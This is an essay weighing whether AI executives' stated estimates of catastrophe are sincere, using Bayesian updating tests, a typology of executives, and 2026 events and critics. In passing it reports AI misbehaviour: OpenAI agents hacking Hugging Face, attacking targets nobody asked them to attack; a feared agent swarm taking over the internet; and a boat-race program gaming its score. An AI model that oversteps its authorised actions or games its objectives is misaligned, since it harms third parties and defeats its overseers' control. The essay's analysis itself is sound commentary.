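Suppose an executive's estimate of catastrophe goes from 10 percent to 25, down to 5 and back to 25. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.1025. Someone who updates honestly from 10 percent moves by only 0.09 on average by the time the truth is known. This executive has already moved more than that, and his uncertainty has grown from 0.09 to 0.1875.

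That looks suspicious, but honest people sometimes meet a run of conflicting evidence. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that someone who starts at 10 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of moving by more than 1.64 in total. The executive would have to swing between 5 and 25 percent almost forty more times to reach that total. Their limit is deliberately cautious, and a calculation for this particular path gives a stricter one. From 10 percent, an honest updater has at most a 40 percent chance of ever reaching 25, then at most a 79 percent chance of falling to 5, and then at most a 20 percent chance of climbing back to 25, so the chance of the whole path is at most about 6 percent. But an observer who searches several executives' remarks over ten years will probably find a path or two this odd.

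This kind of movement is also common among people with no company to protect. Augenblick and Rabin examined estimates that more than three thousand forecasters made for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the estimates moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People move too much when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, so excess movement suggests error more than insincerity. The main version of the test needs a total movement of at least 3 to be reliable, which would take about thirty paths like the executive's. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) adds that researchers can check whether excess movement depends on the strength of the evidence, but this too takes many observations.

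The test is also poorly suited to detecting beliefs that drift with incentives. It detects a tendency to swing back toward 50 percent, but an executive whose beliefs followed his interests would more likely move toward whichever answer suited him. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a different test would detect this better, provided the researcher knows which answer the person wants. Every estimate must also concern the same event. Amodei's public estimates, 10 to 25 percent at first and 25 percent in 2025, show at most one small change, and he may not have been referring to the same event both times.

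### Practical tests

With so few numbers, an observer has to rely on rougher tests of whether evidence or interest changed an executive's view:

- **Timing.** A dated list of new evidence and of changes in the executive's interests shows which came shortly before he changed his view.
- **Other people.** If researchers who own no shares in AI companies became more worried at the same time, evidence is a more likely cause.
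- **Audience.** New evidence should affect what he tells everyone, whereas the stock analysts with conflicts of interest gave small investors a rosier picture than they gave institutions.
- **Old reasons.** A reason that was equally good two years ago doesn't explain why he changed his view now. Conversely, an argument he made before it could benefit him is more credible than one he discovered afterwards.

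### Amodei from 2013 to 2026

Alexander argues that the heads of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His earliest evidence about Amodei is a conversation Amodei had with Yudkowsky and others on October 27, 2013, about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) says it edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what was said.

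Amodei took the subject seriously, but he mostly argued the less worried side. He thought it implausible that an AI would fail in the way Yudkowsky described, by optimizing for smiling faces instead of human happiness and so filling the universe with smiling faces. He thought a system that only answers questions was fairly plausible, and that examining its internal state should not be too hard. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because people couldn't see exactly how its perception worked. He suggested limiting how much an AI remembers, to give it less scope to manipulate people.

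In July 2017, Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk" that people should take seriously, but disagreed with those who thought it likely. He thought there was perhaps a more than 50 percent chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as the technology drew nearer. He said he wasn't trying to slow progress, and that his work might speed it up a little.

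The early warnings were real but milder than the later ones. Amodei's concern grew over the same years as his company, as one might expect of a sales pitch, but he had said in advance what would increase it. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that same summer, records his view that the risk would be much higher if human-level AI arrived soon, through scaling up existing methods, than if it took a long time. By January 2026 he thought continued scaling would make AI better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Someone who held his 2017 view and then saw scaling succeed should have become more worried.

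Amodei's main defense of building AI is also older than Anthropic. He told Wiblin that OpenAI's general idea was that working on safety required being at the forefront of AI. Alexander says Amodei already feared an arms race and hoped to get companies to cooperate. In 2017 Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei can't have invented these ideas for Anthropic's investors, though people at OpenAI also had reason to like the idea that safety required them to lead.

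In January 2026 he was pessimistic about cooperation. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He did see a path to "a slight moderation" in denying those countries chips for a few years and using the time to build more carefully. In the essay's opening part, *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, he allowed that much stronger action might one day be justified, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

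Amodei partly changed his position later in the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here", pointing to the hacking ability of his company's Claude Mythos Preview. He asked for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but he considered it too early to design them.

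Amodei gave two reasons for going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

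The Hugging Face attack is a convincing reason for him to have changed his mind. It happened in July, so he couldn't have cited it in January, and it was the kind of concrete evidence he had said he was waiting for. Faster progress is a less convincing reason because he had predicted it. In January he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on the next generation of AI, and that this feedback loop would "accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years". He should already have allowed for the progress he expected, so it should have made him more worried only if it was faster than he had predicted. It might still have persuaded him that the time to act had come.

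Neither reason answers his objection in January that authoritarian countries would keep going. His September plan deals with those countries only in its third step, in which democracies would try to coordinate with them "to the extent this is possible". But the two essays differ less than their most quotable phrases suggest. In January he already wanted more time for careful development, and in September he promised that "progress will still seem fast". The main change is that by September he wanted companies to limit their rate of progress together.

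He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because developers could not have used the time well. He argued that the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and that studying them to make later ones safe would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a substantial argument, since more capable models do give researchers more to study. But in 2017 he was more hopeful about simple systems. He thought researchers could learn about much more powerful AI from examples such as a program that was supposed to win a boat race and instead circled a lagoon collecting points. He also said then that some dangers would probably appear only in powerful systems, so he hasn't contradicted himself. Still, what he said in 2023 about a pause would be better evidence of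 his reasons than a judgment he made three years later, when his company had moved into the lead.

### Altman and Musk

Altman's statements have varied much more. In 2015 he said that AI would most likely end the world. In 2023 he left extinction out of his Senate testimony but signed the one-sentence statement about it. That November, shortly before the board dismissed him, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", as Lovely reports. The only specific drawback he mentioned in his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, was disruption to the labor market.

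Lovely points out that Altman played down extinction as OpenAI came closer to profit and he to power. Lovely thinks new pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators explains the change in founders like Altman, but allows that their views may have changed as the technology developed. ChatGPT mostly did what its users wanted, which might have reassured Altman, though Lovely doubts that this is much evidence about controlling a superintelligence. It is harder to explain by new evidence why, in 2023, Altman was willing to mention extinction in a statement with hundreds of other signatures but not when he spoke for himself to legislators who could regulate his company.

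Altman became more cautious again after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said "we may have to pace" AI development so that society could prepare. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September he told employees OpenAI was considering a slowdown, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. The attack was striking new evidence, but it also gave Altman a new incentive to sound cautious, because OpenAI needed to look responsible after its agents had hacked another company. His remarks were about giving society time to adapt, so they don't show that he had returned to his 2015 view of extinction.

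Musk has hardly changed his message. By 2014 his warnings were loud enough that Zuckerberg tried to persuade him to soften them. Ten years later he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 percent. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated that he considered human-level AI a greater risk than nuclear weapons, according to Gibson.

Musk's interests changed a great deal over those twelve years. He was one of the main donors to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and later founded xAI to compete with it. If his statements followed his interests, he should have sounded calmer once he owned an AI company, but his statements barely changed while his behavior did. Still, a view that barely moves through twelve years of new evidence may not be carefully considered. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't show whether his was, because they found that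 however little one person's beliefs move, an honest updater could have followed the same path.

Alexander's argument is strongest for the early years. Amodei, Altman and Musk all discussed the danger before they had AI companies to promote, so they were probably sincere at the time. This doesn't show that their later statements were equally sincere, let alone that their estimates were accurate. Altman's record is a good reason to judge early and later statements separately, since someone who was frightened in 2015 could have found it convenient to be less frightened by 2024.

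### Evidence and interest in 2026

Karpf objects that the September call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would require every company to do testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside an AI company would stay independent. He expects that evaluators earning a fraction of the roughly $400,000 that Anthropic offers new staff would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

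Karpf doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity, but the same facts make it harder to tell why Amodei changed his mind, because new evidence and new interests appeared at the same time. Anthropic said in June that it would be good to have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale only days before. In July, Amodei and several OpenAI staff signed a petition on pacing AI development, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

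| 2026 | New evidence | Anthropic's interests | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | AI writes much of Anthropic's code | Valuation up more than sixfold in a year | Amodei calls a substantial slowdown untenable |
| June | Anthropic warns that AI may soon build its own successors | Reported filing for a share sale | Anthropic wants the option to slow or pause |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Share sale in preparation | Amodei and OpenAI staff sign the petition; Altman says "we may have to pace" |
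| September | Amodei reports much faster progress since the summer | In the lead, with the share sale weeks away | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Musk agrees |

Self-interest could explain almost anything here. A leading company might want a slowdown to protect its lead, a company that is behind might want time to catch up, and OpenAI might want to repair its reputation. It isn't clear that the share sale gave Amodei a reason to call for a slowdown, since investors in a fast-growing company may not want to hear that it should slow down.

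Suppose an executive who followed the evidence had a 50 percent chance of calling for a slowdown in September, and one who followed his company's interests had a 40 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so an observer who began at even odds should put the chance that he was following the evidence at 56 percent. If the call had clearly threatened the share sale, an executive who followed his company's interests might have had only a 10 percent chance of making it. The ratio would then be 5, and the observer should put the chance that he was following the evidence at 83 percent.

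Future events may help distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic falls behind while the danger stays the same, an executive who wanted limits on progress to protect its lead should lose interest in them, while one who feared the technology should still want them. If safety research advances rapidly while Anthropic stays ahead, the fearful executive should worry less and the self-interested one should find new reasons for the same limits. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. A good test will be whether the embedded evaluators keep their access after they find something embarrassing. Internal papers showing when Amodei first favored a slowdown would also help, especially if he did so before the company began preparing to sell shares.

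### Researchers as a comparison group

The best comparison available now is with people who see similar evidence but have no stake in an AI company. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, more than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is therefore not unusual among people with much less to gain. However, the question covers more than extinction, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it.

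Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Hinton gave up his job at Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their positions are the opposite of what the sales-pitch theory would predict.

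The 2024 survey can show whether executives' estimates are unusual, but not whether researchers changed their minds in 2026. Comparing different surveys doesn't show that either. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 3 percent in 2022 and 10 percent in May and June 2026. The rise could come entirely from the change in question, because the 2022 figure was for extinction, while the 2026 figure was for a less extreme catastrophe and assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

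The 2026 survey is a useful baseline because it ended just before the Hugging Face attack, and researchers could ask the same experts the same questions again. If those without a financial interest had become much more worried since June, the events Amodei cites would be a good explanation for his change of mind too. If they hadn't, he might have been responding to his company's interests, or to unreleased models that outsiders couldn't see. Evaluators who have studied those models but own no shares in the company could help determine which.

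## What an executive who believed 10–25 percent would be expected to do

An executive who reports a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, here meaning extinction or a permanent loss of control, could be any of at least five kinds of person. Critics who infer disbelief from conduct usually have one kind in mind, a believer with ordinary values who fully controls his company.

A steward believes the figure and thinks his company lowers the risk, for example from 27 percent to 25 percent. A gambler also believes the figure, but accepts the danger for longer lives, wealth or a place in history. Someone who thinks AI is coming whatever he does, and builds it for his own reasons, is also a gambler. A captive would rather slow down, but his board, investors and staff won't let him. A divided believer means what he says in interviews but forgets it when he approves a budget. A disbeliever thinks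 the chance is far below the number he gives. He is either exaggerating on purpose or has talked himself into feeling safe and still quotes an old estimate.

Real people can be mixtures of these. The table treats them separately and predicts how each would behave as a chief executive.

| Conduct | Steward | Gambler | Captive | Divided believer | Disbeliever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing to build | Expected: he thinks quitting adds danger | Expected: he thinks the prize is worth the risk | Expected: the company builds whatever he wants | Expected: he doesn't think of the danger at work | Expected: he sees little danger |
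| Seeking a joint slowdown | Expected: it would cut the risk far more than his company does | Possible: delay may make success likelier, but he may be impatient | Expected: it would ease the pressure from rivals | Possible: he may call for it in speeches and then neglect it | Possible: it could protect a lead or please governments |
| Backing binding rules that also cost his company | Expected: they restrain careless rivals too | Possible: he may accept rules that make success likelier | Possible: he would like them, but his board may lobby against them | Unexpected: at work he notices the cost and not the danger | Unexpected: he would be paying for protection he thinks needless |
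| Saying the same in private as in public | Expected: he can state his case for building openly | Possible: he may hide how much risk he accepts for others | Possible: lawyers may tone down his public remarks | Expected: a general question brings the same fear to mind | Unexpected: he needn't pretend to people he trusts |
| Naming in advance what would make him stop | Expected: he builds only while he thinks it helps | Possible: even he may have a limit | Possible: he can name a limit but not enforce it | Possible: he may write it down and never consult it | Possible: he can promise freely if he never expects to stop |
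| Slowing when the evidence gets worse | Possible: he must judge whether careless rivals would overtake him | Possible: the risk may now exceed what he accepts | Unexpected: others can overrule him | Unexpected: the evidence changes his interviews, not his schedule | Unexpected: he explains the evidence away |
| Accepting a rival's verified offer to stop | Expected: he no longer has a careless rival to stay ahead of | Unexpected: he would lose the prize | Possible: it answers his board's main objection, but the board decides | Possible: a formal offer may force him to think about the danger | Unexpected: he would give up profits to prevent something he doubts |
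| Resigning | Unexpected: someone less careful might take over | Unexpected: he wants to build it himself | Possible: nobody can overrule it, but his successor may be worse | Unexpected: he feels no conflict at work | Unexpected: he has nothing to protest about |

All five would keep building, so the popular argument relies on a fact that hardly distinguishes them. A company's detailed plans may not help much either. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) tries to reconstruct Anthropic's "revealed strategy" from what the company does. On this reading, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead over rivals to pause for safety research. After that it would let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention that permanently changes humanity's prospects. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed,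 but concedes that it might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. A steward and a disbeliever could therefore follow the same plan until it was time to pause.

Calls for a joint slowdown are only slightly more informative. By the end of July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition on pacing, urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI, according to Axios. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. A steward or a captive might well talk like that, but so might a disbeliever in the lead, since slowing every company would keep him ahead. Amodei wrote in September that companies could pace themselves together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown on those terms would require little sacrifice from his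 company, so his attitude to rules that would require a real one is a better test.

A promise to stop under stated conditions can be easier for a disbeliever to make than for a steward. Suppose stopping would lose the company $100 billion. A disbeliever who sees a 1 percent chance that the conditions will ever arise expects the promise to cost $1 billion, while a steward who sees a 25 percent chance expects it to cost $25 billion. The steward may still think the promise worth making, so observers can begin to tell the two apart only when the evidence comes close to meeting the conditions.

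### An illustrative calculation

An observer can combine evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios. Nobody has measured these ratios for AI executives, so the figures here are illustrative. An executive counts as sincere here if he is any of the four kinds who believe the 10–25 percent estimate at least some of the time, and the starting odds that he is sincere are even.

Suppose 90 percent of sincere executives and every disbeliever would keep building. The likelihood ratio for continuing to build is then 0.9. Suppose also that 50 percent of sincere executives, but only 10 percent of disbelievers, would have warned about AI before they had anything to sell, which gives a ratio of 5. The odds of sincerity become

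1 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.5,

or 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82 percent. The 10 percent must include people who were once frightened and have since stopped worrying, because the question is what the executive believes now.

The 82 percent probability of belief is divided among four kinds of believer. If the four are equally likely, each has a probability of about 20 percent, only slightly higher than the 18 percent for disbelief. The calculation makes disbelief unlikely but doesn't show why the executive builds AI.

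Counting related evidence twice inflates the result. Suppose the early warnings consisted of an essay and a talk that repeated it. An observer who gave each a ratio of 5 would reach odds of 22.5 to 1, or 96 percent. But anyone who had written the essay would probably have given the talk too, so the second ratio should compare only people who wrote the essay. If 90 percent of the sincere ones and 80 percent of the others would go on to give the talk, the second ratio is 1.125, and the odds rise only from 4.5 to about 5.1, or 84 percent.

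The same caution applies to witnesses. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had worked at the same company, and Hubinger was replying to Coxon. Their warnings are therefore stronger evidence than one person's warning, but weaker than warnings from three strangers who hadn't heard each other.

Critics can make this mistake in the other direction by treating each new model as further evidence of disbelief. Unless the danger or the executive's situation changed between models, ten are little more evidence than one. Counting them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each, would lower even odds that the executive believes the risk is that high to about 0.35 to 1, or 26 percent.

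The ratios also depend on what the observer thinks executives value. An observer could get the 90 percent by assuming that half of sincere executives accept the gamble and always build, and that 80 percent of the rest build because they think their companies help or because they can't stop them. A critic might assume instead that only a tenth accept the gamble and that 20 percent of the rest would build. Then 28 percent of sincere executives (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) would keep building. The ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.28, and the final probability of sincerity from 82 to 58 percent.

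Values also affect the ratio for early warnings. If 25 percent of disbelievers had issued such warnings, rather than 10 percent, because they enjoyed sounding far-sighted, that ratio would drop from 5 to 2. With the ratio for building at its original 0.9, the probability of sincerity would be 64 percent.

### What sincerity requires

Some commentators think a sincere believer has to stop or leave, and others think he can stay and try to make things safer. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want all the companies to shut down, including Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

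*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that closing one company wouldn't save anyone. It argues that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if he succeeded, some other company or nation would destroy the world instead. It calls for a globally coordinated halt over which AI executives would have no veto.

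If that is right, an executive can't justify closing his company by saying that this alone would prevent the catastrophe, so he needs another premise. He might hold that it is wrong to help build something so dangerous even if others will build it anyway, much as a person might refuse to join a firing squad that has enough members without him. Or he might think the closure would help bring about a global halt, because governments would take notice if a company gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though they might just as easily decide that the business was failing and its owners wanted a more admirable reason for closing it. An executive could reject both premises and still believe the warning.

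Coxon's reasons for leaving were different. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His position relies on the premises that competition will eventually lead even well-intentioned companies to compromise safety, and that he could not change this from inside.

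He also gave up Anthropic shares by resigning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit after four months, two months before any of them would have vested. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The sacrifice makes his sincerity more credible, but a chief executive with the same fears might reasonably stay, because resigning would mean giving up far more influence over the company than a researcher has after four months. Researchers have resigned with similar warnings several times in recent years, as Fortune (2026) notes, so resignation may be a more useful test of belief for staff than for chief executives.

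Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, writing that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios. Staying makes sense if he thinks his research, by improving the chance of a solution, reduces the danger more than his work and reputation increase it by helping the company go faster. Amodei's defense depends on a similar premise about the whole company, that the danger would be greater without it. Coxon and Hubinger had access to much of the same evidence, so they evidently disagreed more about what a person can achieve inside the company than about the danger.

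Amodei's premise has been disputed from the beginning. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to scale up AI systems. The founders can't claim that they never heard the objection, but they may have sincerely found it unpersuasive.

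Zarkesh (2026), a more recent critic, joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. He believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world and that Anthropic began with a sincere premise, but he objects to where that premise leads. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, it has an altruistic reason to stay ahead, and therefore a reason to compromise on safety to do so. He recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see faster progress toward self-improving AI as desirable.

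Zarkesh also thinks the premise gives Anthropic a motive to distrust its competitors, because the more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder they find it to justify their own haste. Coxon similarly told Axios of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Both men had left, and former employees may have their own reasons to believe that leaving was right. Zarkesh describes the opposite bias in himself, writing that he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he was out. If Zarkesh is right about the motive for distrust, a person can be a sincere steward because he has judged his rivals too harshly, and the estimate to examine is his 27 percent rather than his 25 percent.

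Soares has also said what he would ask of someone who stays. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (writing as So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". This fits the steward's column in the table, since a steward should want joint limits and binding rules enough to make sacrifices for them.

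Soares complains that even Amodei's public statements fall short. In a September 2026 interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticizing Anthropic, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone could describe a 10 percent chance that way, but the words fit 25 percent less well. They are an odd choice for a steward who wants public support for a slowdown, and also for a salesman who exaggerates the danger to promote AI. They are consistent with Coxon's report that executives soften their language for the press.

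### Acts that would separate the five

The most direct test of the steward's reasoning would be a rival's offer to stop, with inspections to verify it, if the executive's company does the same. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80 percent of stewards would accept, along with 40 percent of captives and divided believers, 20 percent of gamblers and 10 percent of disbelievers. The earlier result gave each kind of believer a probability of about 20 percent and disbelief 18 percent. If the executive accepts, the chance that he is a steward rises to 42 percent and the chance that he is a disbeliever falls to about 5 percent. If he refuses, the chance that he is a steward falls to 7 percent, while the chances that he is a gambler or a disbeliever rise to 27 percent each. A refusal would therefore be strong evidence against his stated reason for building, but it would not show whether he thought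 the danger was small or worth accepting.

No executive has faced an offer like this. The closest example Zarkesh describes is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Companies guard these figures because they show how fast their models are improving, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" and thinks companies could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. But he suspects that a limit based on them might suit OpenAI's competitive position, and he notes that they are only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, since later training and safety filters also affect it.

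He expects there to be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and doubts that Anthropic could easily separate those arguments from its commercial interests. An outsider would find it harder. A steward might refuse a real offer because the inspections were weak or because a third company was free to continue. A refusal would be informative if the executive had published acceptable terms beforehand and a rival had met them. Failing that, observers could see whether he answered a flawed offer with a better one that required as much sacrifice from his own company. He would also need the authority to accept an offer.

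Unlike an offer, spending on safety could help show what an executive believes. An executive who sees a 25 percent chance of extinction and is willing to take the gamble still wants to survive and enjoy the prize, so he would be expected to spend heavily on precautions that don't slow him down. One who doesn't believe in the risk would be expected to spend only as much as customers, staff and regulators notice. Outsiders could see the difference in the company's budgets for safety work it never advertised, if they had access to them.

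Support for binding rules would distinguish stewards from disbelievers if the bill had a real chance of passing and restricted the executive's own company as tightly as its rivals. A disbeliever could endorse a hopeless bill without giving anything up. Internal messages written before anyone expected them to become public could expose a disbeliever, but not a divided believer, who is also frightened in private.

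An executive's claim to be trapped becomes credible only when he tries to slow development and is stopped, for example if he orders a delay and the board overrules him, or if he asks for the power to stop a release and is refused. The claim is weaker if he and his co-founders together hold a majority of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do on most matters, and he never tests how far the staff and investors would follow him.

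The pause that CA23 attributes to Anthropic's strategy would also be a test, because a steward would give up his lead to make AI safer, while a disbeliever would use it to win. But the test requires a lead, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic's will be less than a month when the time comes. A steward might then judge that his lead was too short to pause, and so behave just like a disbeliever.
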